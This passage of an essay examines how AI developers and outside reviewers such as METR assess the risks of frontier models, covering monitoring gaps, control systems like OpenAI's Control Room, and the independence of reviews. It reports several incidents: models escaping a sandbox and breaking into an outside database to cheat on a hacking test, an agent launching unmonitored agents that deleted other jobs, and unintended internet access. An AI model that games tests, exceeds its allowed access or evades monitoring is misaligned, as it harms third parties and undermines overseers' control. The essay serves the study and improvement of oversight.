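The report describes several such gaps, and Mowshowitz uses them to question whether the company would notice a problem. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and the company found out only because one of them deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Separately, conversations with outside contractors ran without the biological-weapons classifiers for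 about 11 months, over 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz also notes that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, after a similar incident at OpenAI.

These failures show that important safeguards can be missing for months without anyone noticing, which makes the third factor in the formula hard to rate as low. None of them shows that a model was secretly working against the company. The agent's accident also falls outside the report's definition of the threat, which covers deliberate harm but not mistakes. An ordinary hazard analysis would include both, because a safety experiment is lost whether it was deleted deliberately or by mistake.

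Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, which was largely voluntary. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the argument, but his opinion of the company improved moderately. He still accepts that the overall risk from these models was low.

### What METR's review found

METR, which timed programmers working with AI, also reviews developers' risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and in its training of the models to behave well.

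They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is particularly serious because a "low" rating is poor evidence of safety if the method would give a dangerous model the same rating. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

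The difference in reasoning matters because an argument from limited ability gets weaker with each more capable model, while an argument from good monitoring could still hold for the next model if the monitoring keeps up. Anthropic's policy allows an argument from limited ability at first, while the danger is only plausible, but calls for evidence about monitoring and behaviour as the risk gets harder to rule out. The review appeared on October 20, more than three months after the date it covered, so it could not settle the question for models that Anthropic had developed since.

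The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

More access can make an outside review more informative. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought the public report understated how much progress was accelerating.

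Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from this review, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details would help others speed up their own AI research. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. The terms of the review did at least allow METR to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted information.

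### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how they cheated on a hacking test by breaking into a database that held the answers. The database was at Hugging Face, another AI company. One model was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, and the other was unreleased. Neither was available to the public, so an assessment just before public release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

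OpenAI announced in August that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it tightened its sandboxes (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). On September 20, a model in training nevertheless got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network. A separate model that monitors training detected the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

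The September incident supports having several layers of protection, because the monitor worked when the sandbox failed. A safety case written in early September that said the improved sandbox had no route to the internet would have been wrong within weeks. A good safety case therefore has to explain what would limit the harm if one of its claims were false.

During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard, because new abilities can emerge as models improve.

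OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current process of reviewing a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. During research, the most advanced models train without live internet access. Once staff start using a model, they may connect it to the internet, company messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. After release, OpenAI also has to deal with deliberate misuse by large numbers of people. OpenAI acknowledges that these reviews slow down releases, but the first one happens before the model can reach most of the company's systems.

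OpenAI has also built software that enforces part of the process. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Before the model produces output, the software checks with a central service, Control Room, whether the job may continue. If staff or a monitor orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

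This is better than a document that nobody opens after signing it. But the software can check only that someone has approved a safety case, not whether the argument is sound. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, and a hidden problem could continue for months before then.

### When the developer is also the assessor

At both companies, the developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, rates the risk and decides what outsiders may see. Its staff have to do much of this work because they know the models best, but their company loses customers and investors if it delays a release. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough.

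Outside reviewers also have conflicts of interest. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges also says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

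Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares this to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the arrangement as far less independent than bank examination, because access depends on the company's own policies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomes the step but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

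These criticisms show that METR can't guarantee that Anthropic is safe, but its reviews can still be useful. METR has published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. Its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect which information a reviewer sees than what it writes about that information.

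In November 2026, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the present arrangements lacked, among other things, defined acceptable risks and independent verification. The two gaps are connected, because a reviewer can't verify that a risk is acceptable until someone has said how much risk is acceptable.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the current talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor could check a claim like "Our monitors cover 95% of agents' work and catch eight out of ten planted violations" in a few weeks, but "The risk is low" is too vague to audit.

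### Assess the use, assess the model, or refuse the trade

One position is that reviewers should assess each use of a model rather than the model itself. A hospital can compare a model with its current staff and measure patient outcomes, which the developer can only guess at. This approach also avoids blocking many useful applications because one is dangerous. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doesn't defend this position directly, but gives it some support. It questions precise-looking estimates of catastrophe and argues that new risks are likely to resemble old ones more than people assume, and to need less sweeping remedies.

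Assessing each use works well for ordinary harms and benefits, but under this approach nobody assesses some cases. A criminal won't complete an assessment before using a model to attack a power grid. In the July test, Hugging Face was not a customer, and no hospital or bank could have assessed a use that existed only inside OpenAI.

Others want the model assessed before release. OpenAI's *AI policy window* supports mandatory national rules based on what models can do, along with state bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases. A single assessment can protect people from a danger that each customer would otherwise have to discover separately. Also, only the developer can test a model without its safeguards or change its training.

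The main weakness of this position is that it sets release as the deadline. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing much of the work before the final training run, when changing course is easier. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising for misalignment than a review of one model at its public release. Either approach would cover models like Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release.

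A stricter position holds that no benefit can justify certain risks. Its supporters would set a fixed limit on the chance of a catastrophe, even for a model expected to lead to new medicines, because the harm would be permanent and would fall on people who had no say in the release.

Anthropic's earlier policy came close to this by committing the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now recommends such standards for the whole industry without promising to follow them alone. It argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued. This is a serious objection to one company stopping alone, but any company can make it, and none can easily disprove it. The objection would be much weaker if a regulator applied the same limit to every company.

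The organisations that use a model and its developer should probably divide the assessment. The organisations should assess ordinary benefits and harms, because they can compare the model with what they would otherwise use. The developer should assess severe dangers before its staff use the model widely, with outside review and a fixed limit on risk set by someone other than the developer. Below that limit, the developer should still weigh risk against benefit, since a slightly better chatbot does not justify even a small chance of catastrophe. Nobody can yet measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to apply a numerical limit with confidence, so for now the limit will have to be a standard of evidence, such as a strong argument that an independent reviewer accepts.

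### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer should first settle the terms. If the developer can veto the review, readers should know that, and the reviewer should be free to say whether any redaction affected a conclusion. The reviewer then needs evidence that could change the verdict:

| Ask to see | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The thresholds in force when testing began, and every later change | Whether the company moved a limit after a model had crossed it |
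| The full list of incidents and near misses, with the date each began and the date someone noticed | How long a safeguard can fail before anyone finds out |
| A map of the staff, computers and tools that monitors don't cover | Where a model could act unseen |
| Results from planted violations, including ones the monitoring team didn't expect | What share of real violations the monitors would catch |
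| The risk with and without the release, and the assumptions about competitors | Whether "marginal" hides a large total |
| Measured benefits from the main uses, and how much a delay or restricted release would cost | What people would get in return for the risk |
| Internal objections, and the name of whoever overruled them | Whether the company's own experts accept the argument |

The full list of incidents is especially important because Anthropic described the failures in its August report as only a representative sample. A reviewer could check the list by choosing a few weeks at random and searching the original logs for incidents that aren't on it.

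Reviewers can also learn from asking the developer direct questions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave the company a checklist of questions about factors that could make the test results misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in the results. Such answers are only as reliable as the people who give them, so a reviewer should ask for a document or log supporting each important answer and be able to interview the engineers without their managers present.

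Finally, the reviewer should ask what would make the verdict out of date. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the review should name the abilities that would change that and the tests that would detect them. The developer should agree to stop expanding the model's use if a test shows one of those abilities, and to bring the reviewer back before resuming.
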